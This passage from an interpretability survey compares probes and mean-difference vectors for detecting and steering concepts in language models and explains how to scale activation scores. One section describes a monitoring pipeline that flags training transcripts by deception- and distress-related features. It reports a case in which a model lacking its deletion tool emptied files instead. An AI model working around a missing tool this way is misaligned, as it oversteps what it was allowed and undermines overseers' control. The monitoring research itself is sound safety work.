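A more basic reason to question adding a probe to an activation is that the effect depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unlike the effect of adding a difference of activations. Suppose a researcher rewrites every activation with its first entry doubled, which changes only the notation. The difference in means (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), so adding it has the same effect as before. But the probe (1, −0.8) must become (0.5, −0.8) to give the same scores. Adding the new probe raises the first entry by 0.5, which is 0.25 in the old notation, whereas adding the old probe would have raised it by 1. Mathematicians call the probe a dual vector because it belongs to the space of functions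 that turn activations into numbers.

The same freedom exists at the output of a language model, where the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(h·γ(y)). Here h is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no probability changes if we replace γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀) and h with A⁻ᵀh, for any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ₀, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new dot product is h·γ(y) − h·γ₀, and the second term is the same for every token. Whether two concept vectors are perpendicular depends on A, so we cannot determine it from the model's outputs.

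In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a way to choose A. Their causal inner product is a dot product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, have perpendicular vectors. They estimate it with the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary, which amounts to whitening those vectors. In the transformed coordinates, a single vector can both read and steer a concept. Steering with that vector should change the target concept without changing the probabilities of concepts that can vary independently of it.

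The same three researchers and Todd Nief have since criticised this approach in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), because it controls differences between logits, the raw outputs h·γ(y), and those differences do not determine the probabilities. To adapt their example with invented numbers, suppose a model completes "He is my" with logits of 2 for "father", 0 for "mother" and 2 for "friend". The probabilities are 47%, 6% and 47%. Steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" at 47%. Raising the logit for "mother" to 4 puts it 2 above "father" but cuts "friend" to 11%. Lowering the logit for "father" to −2 instead also puts "mother" 2 above "father", but raises "friend" to 87%.

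Their alternative, dual steering, uses a second description of the activation. Let φ(h) be the average of all the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns when its final activation is h. A probe β is the same kind of vector as an unembedding vector, because each forms a dot product with an activation. It therefore makes sense to add the probe to φ(h) and look for the activation that matches the result:

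φ(h_new) = φ(h) + tβ,

where t sets the strength. Park and colleagues prove that, of all the activations with a given probe score, this method reaches the one whose output distribution is closest to the original. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the outputs also divide cleanly into pairs such as "father" and "mother" and neutral tokens such as "friend", the method disturbs the off-target probabilities as little as possible. Plain addition minimises the distance between activations instead, and that distance has no fixed relation to the change in outputs.

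In practice, the method takes many small steps. At each one it solves

(C + αI)v = β,

where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current output probabilities, and moves the activation a short way along v. Without the small constant α, the equation would often have no solution. If the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", for instance, C contains no variation in the direction of "mother".

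Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. Plain addition and dual steering both produced the target concept, but plain addition disturbed unrelated outputs more. In one example, a sentence about costs to taxpayers containing the phrase "to build and", the goal was to shift probability from base verbs such as "maintain" to third-person forms such as "maintains". Plain addition gave considerable probability to the unrelated token "to" during the shift, while dual steering moved probability directly from one verb form to the other.

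Plain addition often worked better when the direction was a difference between mean activations. With these directions, it kept the total probability of the paired tokens steady for several concepts, although the ranking of other tokens could still shift. This fits the theory, since a difference between activations is the right kind of vector to add to an activation. All these results concern the final layer, but most steering takes place in the middle layers, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers to future work.

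### Detection and steering along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker used the family w(λ) to test whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best steering vector. They tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer about 44% of the way through each. They used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness, and 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, for sentiment. They computed 13 directions with λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, and added δ as the end point.

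They scored each direction as a detector by its AUROC on held-out texts. To score it as a steering vector, they added it to the model's activations and measured how much this raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared all directions at the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences.

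Detection was best near λ = τ for both concepts in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference in means. Steering was strongest much closer to the difference in means, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of δ. This pattern is expected from the filter argument, and a calculation that counted only the part of each push along δ predicted where in the family of directions steering would peak in all six cases.

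Sentiment looked like an exception when Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from longer text than they used for steering. With directions computed from the first 120 words of each review and prompts containing only the first 24, the best detector steered about as well as δ, and directions in between steered 27 to 56% better. When they used the same short prompts for both, the direction at λ = τ had 22 to 54% of the effect of δ. The advantage of the intermediate directions vanished in two models and shrank in the third.

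In a matched test for truthfulness on Gemma, the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than δ, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the effect of δ by two-thirds. The best steering direction was still closer to δ than the best detector was. That ordering also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in the four cases where rotating the activation instead of adding to it allowed a comparison. This ordering is the study's firmest result. The claim that δ itself is the best steering vector is weaker, and all the evidence on truthfulness comes from one dataset.

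Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. They moved the mean difference δ with the forward map and the probe with the transpose of the reverse map, because the two kinds of vector transform differently. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's AUROC above chance. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's steering effect. This share was smaller than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the gap is suggestive at most, because the percentages measure different things and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

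### Detection and steering across 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared more methods on many more concepts. For each of 500 concepts, they had a language model write texts that expressed it, and they trained every method on 144 examples. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. For detection, the test texts included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each method and concept, using half of the instructions, and scored the output on the other half.

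| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. In the two rows for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to break activations into many features, choosing the feature that best detected each concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can do reasonably well at both tasks if its training rewards both. None of the directions matched asking the model for the concept in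 the prompt.

Differences in the texts probably explain much of the apparent conflict between the equal detection scores and the large gap that Sadeghi and Becker found. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914 on AxBench, so the vocabulary alone was enough to identify most of the concepts. True and false answers to the same question share much more of their wording, so the concept accounts for less of the variation and cancelling the rest is more useful.

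### Layers where even the mean difference fails

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered with differences in means throughout and still found many failures. The tasks, such as completing "Paris is the capital of", had single-token answers. On Gemma-2-2B, a logistic-regression probe classified the activations with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

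The logit lens was a better predictor of where steering would work. It applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. Billa measured its accuracy as how often the correct answer ranked first. In five models, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of the steering effect across 24 pairs of answer classes. The proposed explanation is that steering works where the direction already lines up with the output tokens.

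Part of this correlation comes from concepts with almost no logit-lens accuracy and almost no steering effect. Without these concepts, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stays above 0.8 on the larger ones. The rule may also be specific to one-token factual answers, for which steering worked only at late layers in Gemma-2-2B. By contrast, the "weddings" vector of Turner and colleagues worked best at layer 6 of 48, and Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment before the midpoint of their models.

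### Directions from a nonlinear classifier

A linear probe can miss a concept whose presence depends on several directions at once. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) extract directions from a nonlinear classifier called a recursive feature machine. Their work later appeared in *Science* (MIT News, 2026).

The method first fits a classifier that labels an activation according to its distance from each training example. It then computes the classifier's gradient g at every training example, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction fastest. Averaging the matrices ggᵀ gives a matrix M, and the next round measures the distance between activations x and z as

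√[(x − z)ᵀM(x − z)].

Differences along directions that affected the prediction now get more weight. After several rounds, the concept vectors are the leading eigenvectors of M, the directions along which the squared gradients are largest on average.

If the classifier were linear with weights w, every gradient would equal w and the leading eigenvector would be w, up to its sign. The method therefore extends the probe, not the difference in means, and by the filter argument it should be better at reading concepts than at steering. Yet Beaglehole and colleagues report that adding these vectors at every layer can steer models towards many concepts, including some for which earlier contrastive methods failed. This is evidence that the filter argument does not always hold. But they set the steering strength separately for each concept and model, and success at some strength is a weaker test than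 a comparison at equal side effects.

Their detection results on Llama-3.1-8B show a modest benefit from the nonlinear step. On the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, the recursive feature machine reached 91.6% accuracy with its best single layer, compared with 92.0% for linear regression and 92.8% for logistic regression. When they applied directions learned from question answering to hallucinations in general, it reached 82.0%, compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. Combining the scores from all layers raised linear regression to 84.0% on this second task. The best combination that included a recursive feature machine reached 84.6%, so most of the gain came from using more layers.

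### Choosing an estimator

For scoring texts, a regularised discriminant or probe is the better choice when there are enough labelled examples to tune λ on held-out data and the new texts resemble those examples. The resemblance matters because the weights depend on how the noise was correlated in the labelled examples. If the correlation in the worked example drops from 0.8 to zero in new texts, the AUROC of (1, −0.8) falls from 0.88 to 0.71, while that of δ stays at 0.76. The discriminant has the higher AUROC only when the correlation exceeds 0.4. With few examples, or with new texts from an unfamiliar source, the difference in means or a large λ is safer.

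For steering, the difference in means is the better starting point. The results on sentiment suggest computing it from the same kind of prompt that will be steered. Values of λ from about 10τ upwards are also worth trying. Someone with only a trained probe can multiply it by the covariance of the activations to obtain its pattern. At the final layer, dual steering can use the probe directly.

A recursive feature machine is worth its extra complexity when linear probes detect a concept poorly or don't generalise to related tasks. If it uses several directions or layers, though, its output is no longer a projection score and can't be interpreted as the amount of one vector.

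Researchers can use different vectors to monitor a concept and to steer it. A study that monitors with a probe and steers with a difference in means should report the cosine similarity between the two vectors, because a result obtained with one may not hold for the other.

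## Turning an activation into a score: length, angle and the zero point

To score a text along a concept direction, the researcher has to decide whether the activation's length should count and which activation should score zero. These decisions can reverse the order of two texts or change the sign of their scores, even when the direction stays the same.

### Four formulas and one example

Let v be the direction as the estimator produced it, u the same direction scaled to length one, h an activation and θ the angle between h and u. Let m be a reference mean, such as the average activation over neutral text. The usual scores are:

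| Score | Formula | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | v·h = ‖v‖ ‖h‖ cos θ | Both lengths and the angle |
| Projection | u·h = ‖h‖ cos θ | The activation's length and the angle |
| Cosine | (u·h) / ‖h‖ = cos θ | The angle only |
| Centred projection | u·(h − m) = u·h − u·m | The projection, measured from the reference mean |

Take u = (1, 0) and two activations, a = (3, 4) and b = (5, 12), whose lengths are 5 and 13. With v = (2, 0) as the unscaled direction and m = (4, 0) as the reference mean, the scores are:

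| Score | a | b | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 6 | 10 | b |
| Projection | 3 | 5 | b |
| Cosine | 0.60 | 0.38 | a |
| Centred projection | −1 | 1 | b |
| Centred cosine | −0.24 | 0.08 | b |

For a single concept, the raw dot product ranks texts in the same order as the projection, but the two can rank a pair of concepts differently within one text. Suppose a second concept has the unscaled direction (0, 0.5). For activation a, the raw dot products are 6 for the first concept and 2 for the second, but the projections are 3 and 4. When v is a difference in means, its length is the distance between the means of the two example sets, so raw dot products tend to be larger for concepts whose example sets lie far apart.

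Projection and cosine rank a and b differently because b has more of the concept (5 against 3) but also much more of everything else (12 against 4). If features combine by addition, an unrelated feature perpendicular to u lowers the cosine but doesn't change the projection. The projection is then the better estimate of how much of the concept is present, while the cosine measures the concept's share of the activation. The cosine also levels off as the concept gets stronger. With the second entry fixed at 4, first entries of 3, 6 and 12 give cosines of 0.60, 0.83 and 0.95, so equal increases in the cosine don't correspond to equal increases in the concept's strength.

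Centring a projection subtracts the same number, u·m, from every score, so it can change signs but not the order of two texts or the gap between their scores. Centring before taking a cosine changes both the length and the angle of the activation, so it can change the order, as in the last row of the table. The cosine also depends on all of m, including the part perpendicular to u. For example, the projections stay at 3 and 5 whether we centre on (0, 4) or (0, 12), but the cosines for a and b are 1.00 and 0.53 in the first case and 0.35 and 1.00 in the second. Anyone who reports centred cosines should therefore say which texts they averaged to get m.

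### What the network's normalisation layers do to length

The architecture provides an argument for the cosine. In most current language models, each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write this as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(Norm(h(ℓ−1))),

where F stands for the attention block and feedforward network of layer ℓ. A common form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its root mean square, which is ‖h‖/√d for an activation with d entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Leaving out the gains, (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), and so does (6, 8) or any other positive multiple of (3, 4). LayerNorm, an older form, also subtracts the average of the entries first.

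Suppose that some part of the next block takes a dot product of its weights w with this normalised input. Writing g for the vector w with each entry multiplied by the matching gain, the result is

√d (g·h) / ‖h‖ = √d ‖g‖ cos(angle between g and h).

The first linear step of every block thus computes a cosine score, up to a constant, although the direction in question includes the gains.

Length still has an effect, because only the copy is normalised. The block's output is added to the unnormalised stream, where it turns a short activation further than a long one. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a by 11 degrees and b by only 4. This is why McClendon and colleagues claim only that the next computation depends far more on direction than on scale.

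*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) tested the importance of direction by intervening on it. The study separated the part of the activation in a small subspace close to the predicted token's direction from the rest, which covers more than 99% of the dimensions. Randomising the direction of this larger part while keeping its length changed the output in nearly every case. Reducing its length had much less effect. This is causal evidence about the models' general behaviour, but not about any particular concept.

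### How much activation length varies

Length would hardly matter for scoring if all activations were equally long. One reason to expect roughly equal lengths is that vectors with many independent, normally distributed entries almost always have nearly the same length. For vectors with 4,096 such entries, the coefficient of variation of their length (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 1%.

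Real activations vary more in length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured them in seven models on ten collections of text, from news and code to biomedical questions. The table gives the coefficient of variation of the lengths three-quarters of the way through each model, averaged over the collections.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
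|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

At the last prompt token, activation lengths in the Llama and Qwen models cluster within several per cent of their average. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found that the standard deviation of length was 2.5 to 7.3% of the mean at the last token of TruthfulQA questions in four models, so they treat activations as points on a sphere.

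Gemma-2-9B is an exception. Its coefficient ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step in Gemma, which rescales each block's output before it joins the residual stream. Guda reports that lengths concentrate in all eighteen models in that study, including Gemma models of the same size. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the prompts explain the difference.

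A projection score from layer 10 is not comparable with one from layer 30, even for the same text, because activation length also depends on depth. The residual stream is a running sum, and sums of many vectors tend to be long. For example, 16 perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 4, and 64 of them to one of length 8. Aparin and Gaintseva found that average length increases with depth. They also found that the variation around the average is fairly small at middle and later layers in the Llama and Qwen models, and smallest after the last block in all seven models.

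Differences between model families can be much larger. Sadeghi and Becker measured variances that correspond to standard deviations per entry of about 0.1 in a Llama model and 60 to 80 in a Gemma model. A projection of 6 would be enormous in the Llama model but negligible in the Gemma model.

The ratio of two activations' projections equals the ratio of their cosines times the ratio of their lengths, which for b and a is 0.64 × 2.6 = 1.67. With a coefficient of variation of 8%, an activation one standard deviation longer than average is 1.17 times as long as one that is a standard deviation shorter. This difference can reverse a ranking only if the two cosines are within 17% of each other. At Gemma's 52.7%, the length ratio is 3.2, so reversals should be common.

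Even an 8% variation in length can put scores in the wrong order when all activations share a large background component, because the background makes their cosines similar. Suppose one text's activation has a cosine of 0.52 with the concept direction and a length of 92, and another's has a cosine of 0.50 and a length of 108. Their projections are 47.8 and 54.0, so the text with the smaller angle to the concept direction gets the lower score. Subtracting a reference mean lowers both scores equally, so it does not restore the order. If the difference in length is only noise, dividing each activation by its length and then subtracting a reference cosine does restore it.

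### First tokens and very large coordinates

The figures for all prompt tokens in the table are high mainly because of outliers at the beginning of the text. For example, if the first activation in a 100-token prompt has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1, the coefficient of variation is 495%.

These outliers get their length from a few very large entries, which *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls massive activations. "Activation" here means one number in the vector. An entry counts as massive if its size is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, and some are about 100,000 times larger than other entries. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear only in entries 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break.

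Their values hardly change from one text to another. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting them to zero severely damages the model, while replacing them with their average over many texts does little harm. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examined the whole activation vector at the affected token in Qwen3-4B. After the layer where the large entry appears, the vector's length stays nearly constant through the middle layers, and its direction is nearly the same for every input. A concept score at that token is therefore almost constant and carries very little information about the text.

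These tokens seem to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The attention weights in each part of a block must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. McClendon and colleagues explain that the spare weight collects at a token with little content, usually the first, because every later position can attend to it.

Dropping the first token is not always enough. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its very large coordinates at the first full stop unless the text begins with the special start token. If the start token comes after that full stop, both positions have them. The affected coordinates also differ between training runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of one small model, Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, and found that no two versions shared any of their three largest coordinates. A list of coordinates to exclude therefore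 applies to only one trained model, and locating the longest activations is safer than assuming where they are.

A single very large entry in an activation can make a concept look absent under a cosine score, even when the concept is as strong as before. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, all of size 1, and a projection of 20 onto a concept direction. Its length is 64, so the cosine is 0.31. Now raise one entry to 1,000, and let the concept direction have a zero there. The projection is still 20, but the length rises to about 1,002 and the cosine falls to 0.02.

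The large coordinate affects a projection differently, because it can add an offset to the score. The entries of a unit vector in 4,096 dimensions have a typical size of 1/64. If the concept direction has an entry of that size at the large coordinate, it adds about 16 to the projection, nearly as much as the concept itself. Centring removes this offset if the coordinate has the same value in every text and the reference mean comes from the same token position. The offset remains when tokens that have the large coordinate are compared with tokens that don't, so a maximum over a whole transcript may select the first token.

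The distortion is even greater when comparing two activations. If both have the entry of 1,000, with the same sign, their cosine is above 0.99 however much the other 4,095 entries differ. Any strong component that all texts share has the same effect on a smaller scale. For *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built a searchable database of 26 million activations and found that without correction, searches for similar activations mostly returned generic ones. They subtracted the average activation before storing the activations. For each search, they also removed the principal components with the most variance, which otherwise dominate the cosine.

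### Whether length carries information about a concept

Dividing an activation by its length would discard evidence if the length indicated whether a concept was present. In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether it does by training three kinds of linear probe, one on the raw activation h, one on the unit-length activation h/‖h‖ and one on the length ‖h‖ alone. They used the same seven models and four two-class datasets. The table shows accuracies averaged over the models.

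| Dataset | Concept | Raw | Unit length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |

The raw and unit-length probes differed by at most 0.9 percentage points in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The length-only probes scored between 45.2% and 57.9%, where chance is about 50%. The result also holds for Gemma-2-9B, where lengths vary most. Large variation in length is therefore not evidence that the model uses length to represent these concepts.

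This is good evidence that cosine scores lose little in binary classification of sentiment or toxicity. On TruthfulQA, all seven length-only probes were above 50%, by 0.5 to 7.9 points, so length may carry a little information there, but it evidently adds nothing to what the direction already provides.

The experiment also cannot show whether length helps to distinguish mild toxicity from severe toxicity, because its labels have only two values. A score read as an amount has to make that distinction. Nor does the experiment show whether length matters when texts are scored along a fixed direction, because each kind of probe learned its own weights. A probe trained on raw activations can learn weights that are insensitive to the background, but a score along a fixed difference in means includes whatever background that direction contains. Raw and unit-length probes can therefore be equally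 accurate even when projection and cosine scores along one fixed direction rank texts differently.

Nor does the result make length irrelevant when changing a model's activations: the same study found that it affects how fluent steered text is.

### Choosing what zero means

A projection or cosine of zero means that the activation, measured from the zero vector, is at a right angle to the concept direction. RMSNorm also measures length from the zero vector, but that vector does not represent text without the concept. The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues uses this zero point, so a negative anger score in that study does not by itself mean less anger than in neutral text.

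Dalili and colleagues provide an example in which this zero has practical consequences. Their steering method multiplies the strength of each intervention by

s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between the activation and the difference in means, and κ is 20 by default. The purpose is to steer less when an activation already agrees with the desired behaviour. At a cosine of zero, s is one half. If a shared background gave every activation a cosine of 0.1, s would be about 0.02 for all of them, whether or not they agreed with the desired behaviour.

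A researcher who wants a more meaningful zero has to subtract something. Three references are common: the midpoint of the two class means, the mean of neutral text and the mean of a large corpus. In the running example, suppose that the positive examples have an average projection of 7, the negative examples 1, neutral text 2 and a large corpus 6, as might happen with a concept like formality in a corpus of mostly formal documents. The scores of a and b are then:

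| Reference | Its projection | a | b | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the class means | 4 | −1 | 1 | Halfway between the two example sets |
| Neutral text | 2 | 1 | 3 | As much as text chosen as neutral |
| Corpus mean | 6 | −3 | −1 | As much as the average text in the corpus |

Activation b scores exactly 2 units above a with any of the three references, but whether a single text scores above or below zero depends on the reference. Activation a is below the midpoint and the corpus average but above neutral text.

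The midpoint suits a yes-or-no decision. If the two sets have the same spread along u and the concept is present in half of all new texts, a threshold at the midpoint makes the fewest errors. It depends on how extreme the examples were, though. If the positive examples expressed rage instead of annoyance, the midpoint would rise and some annoyed texts would get negative scores. It is also wrong for rare concepts. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ in each set, the threshold with the fewest errors is

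midpoint + [σ² / (gap between the means)] × ln(number without the concept / number with it).

If σ = 2 and one text in a hundred is positive, this moves the threshold from 4 to about 7.1, slightly above the average score of the positive texts.

A corpus mean is useful when nobody has chosen a concept yet, as in Balasubramanian and Feizi's database, whose mean comes from about 3,900 documents of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. But the zero point depends on what the corpus contains. If nearly all its documents share a property, such as being in English, a typical text with that property scores close to zero. If the property is rare, a typical text without it scores just below zero. Very large coordinates can also distort the mean. In a passage of 1,024 tokens, a single token with a coordinate 1,000 times the typical size raises the mean of that coordinate by about one typical value,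 and one with a coordinate 100,000 times the typical size raises it by almost a hundred. Leaving these tokens out of the mean avoids the distortion.

A neutral mean comes closest to a zero that stands for absence, provided that someone can say what neutral text is. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, let the model decide. They wanted to know whether a language model's decisions about loans, court cases, university admissions and medical questions depend on gender or race. For each text in a separate dataset, they computed how much more probability the model gave to one end of the concept than to the other, for example to femaleness than to maleness. Texts with no strong association either way count as neutral, and their average activation at the chosen layer, h̄, supplies the zero point:

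ρ = (h − h̄)·u.

A sentence without gendered words may not be neutral by this definition, because the model may associate the occupation it describes with women. A score of zero also does not mean that gender is absent. Because the scale runs between two opposites, a text about a man and a woman may score the same as a text about no one.

The audit uses this zero as a common starting point. It subtracts ρu from each activation to remove its score, then adds λ times a rescaled gender or race vector, with λ going from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For each λ, it records the model's decision, such as the probability of a "bad" credit rating. The slope of a straight line fitted to these results measures sensitivity. Cyberey and colleagues state that the choice of starting point shifts the line's intercept but not its slope.

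That is exactly true if the output changes linearly along the direction. If output = c + sλ, starting δ further along gives (c + sδ) + sλ, and the slope is still s. But three of the four tasks use probabilities as outputs, which must flatten out near 0 and 1. On the standard logistic curve, for example, the slope is 0.25 at the centre and 0.10 two units away. A different set of neutral texts could therefore make the same model appear more or less sensitive to gender. The effect should be small where the eleven outputs lie close to a straight line, which a plot can show.

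## Scaling scores against a reference set

A fear score of 2.0 could be high, low or average, because its size depends on the model, the layer and the zero point. Interpreting it requires comparing it with the scores of other texts, called the reference set, along the same direction. Two reasonable reference sets can lead to opposite conclusions about the same text.

Suppose a text scores 2.0 for fear and 3.0 for joy. The table compares these scores with those of ordinary text and crisis helpline conversations, using the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations (SD) between a score and the reference mean.

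| Reference set | Fear: mean (SD) | Joy: mean (SD) | Fear z-score | Joy z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1.5 (0.25) | 2.8 (0.4) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Crisis conversations | 2.2 (0.5) | 2.0 (0.5) | −0.4 | 2.0 |

Joy has the higher raw score, but this much fear is more unusual in ordinary text than this much joy. Compared with the average crisis conversation, the text has slightly less fear and far more joy.

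The z-score is one of five common ways to scale a score. To apply all five to the same text, suppose that scores for ordinary texts are normally distributed and range from 0.7 to 2.3 for fear and from 1.5 to 4.1 for joy. Suppose fear scores average 1.2 for calm texts and 2.8 for frightened texts, and joy scores average 2.4 for joyless texts and 4.4 for joyful texts. In the last row, ordinary text counts as text without the concept.

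| Method | Formula for a score s | Fear | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | (s − reference mean) / reference SD | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Percentile | Percentage of reference scores below s | 98 | 69 |
| Min-max | (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Class means | (s − mean without the concept) / (mean with it − mean without it) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Threshold at 5% false positives | Flag s if it exceeds 95% of scores from texts without the concept | Flagged | Not flagged |

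### Z-scores

Z-scores are useful for comparing measurements whose raw units differ, such as scores from different layers. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, needed them because they measured how one part of a model influences another. Their prompts listed the arrows in a small graph with nodes A, B and C. One question was whether a path led from A to C through B, and another was whether an arrow led directly from A to C.

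They examined three attention heads, which are the parallel units inside attention blocks, and one later point in the residual stream. At each site, they took the difference between the mean activations for the two questions, removed the part that distinguished true from false answers and scaled the result to a unit vector u. The coordinate of an activation h is then

z = u·(h − h̄) / s,

where h̄ is the mean activation over a set of reference prompts and s is the standard deviation of their projections. The reference prompts used four sets of invented node names, separate from those in the test prompts.

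To measure influence, Mohapatra and Bassett shifted a head's output by two standard deviations in each direction and recorded the response at a later site in that site's standard deviations. In the model Falcon-H1-1.5B, a shift of one standard deviation at the first head moved the third head by 0.011 standard deviations under the path question and 0.024 under the direct-arrow question. They used the same u, h̄ and s for both questions. If they had standardised each question's activations separately, both sets would have averaged zero and the difference between them would have disappeared.

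The standard deviation also depends on the mix of texts in the reference set. If the set contains two equally large groups whose mean scores are d apart, each with standard deviation σ, the overall standard deviation is √(σ² + d²/4). When d is much larger than σ, this is about d/2, so typical members of the two groups have z-scores near −1 and 1 however far apart the groups are. A z-score of only 1 can therefore mean that a text clearly belongs to the higher-scoring group.

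Outliers cause a similar problem. If 99 ordinary texts have a mean fear score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, adding one corrupted text with a score of 11.5 raises the mean to 1.6 and the standard deviation to about 1.0. The z-score of a text with a fear score of 2.0 then falls from 2.0 to 0.4. Small reference sets are also unreliable. With 20 normally distributed scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16%.

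A z-score of 2 is at about the 98th percentile if the reference scores are normally distributed, but with other distributions as many as a fifth of the reference scores can be at least that high.

### Percentiles

Percentiles require no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, and a few extreme reference texts hardly affect them. Anthropic used percentiles of sparse-autoencoder feature activations, not of projection scores along differences in means, to monitor transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Feature activations are computed with a different formula, but the percentile step would be the same for projection scores.

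An automated pipeline first selected features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. Anthropic flagged a sampled transcript if a feature's maximum activation on it was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline discarded clusters in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining clusters.

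In one of the transcripts this process found, a bug had left the model without its tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this.

The later filtering is essential because a 99th-percentile rule flags about 1% of transcripts for each feature even if nothing is wrong. With 50 independent features, it would flag about 39% of transcripts for at least one. A high percentile means a score is rare in the reference set, and rare scores can be harmless.

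Percentiles distort the distances between scores. In ordinary text, raising the fear score from 1.5 to 2.0 moves a text from the 50th to the 98th percentile, while raising it from 2.0 to 2.5 adds only about two more points. Any score above the highest reference score gets 100, however much higher it is. With 50 reference texts, each one accounts for two percentile points, which is too coarse to locate the 99th percentile.

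### Min-max scaling

Min-max scaling makes the lowest score 0 and the highest 1, which is convenient for plotting. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used it to compare layers. They added a concept vector to the activation at one of ten token positions and asked the model which position, if any, they had altered. At each layer, they computed a direction from the difference between trials in which the model named a position and trials in which it answered "none". They took the cosine between new trials and that direction.

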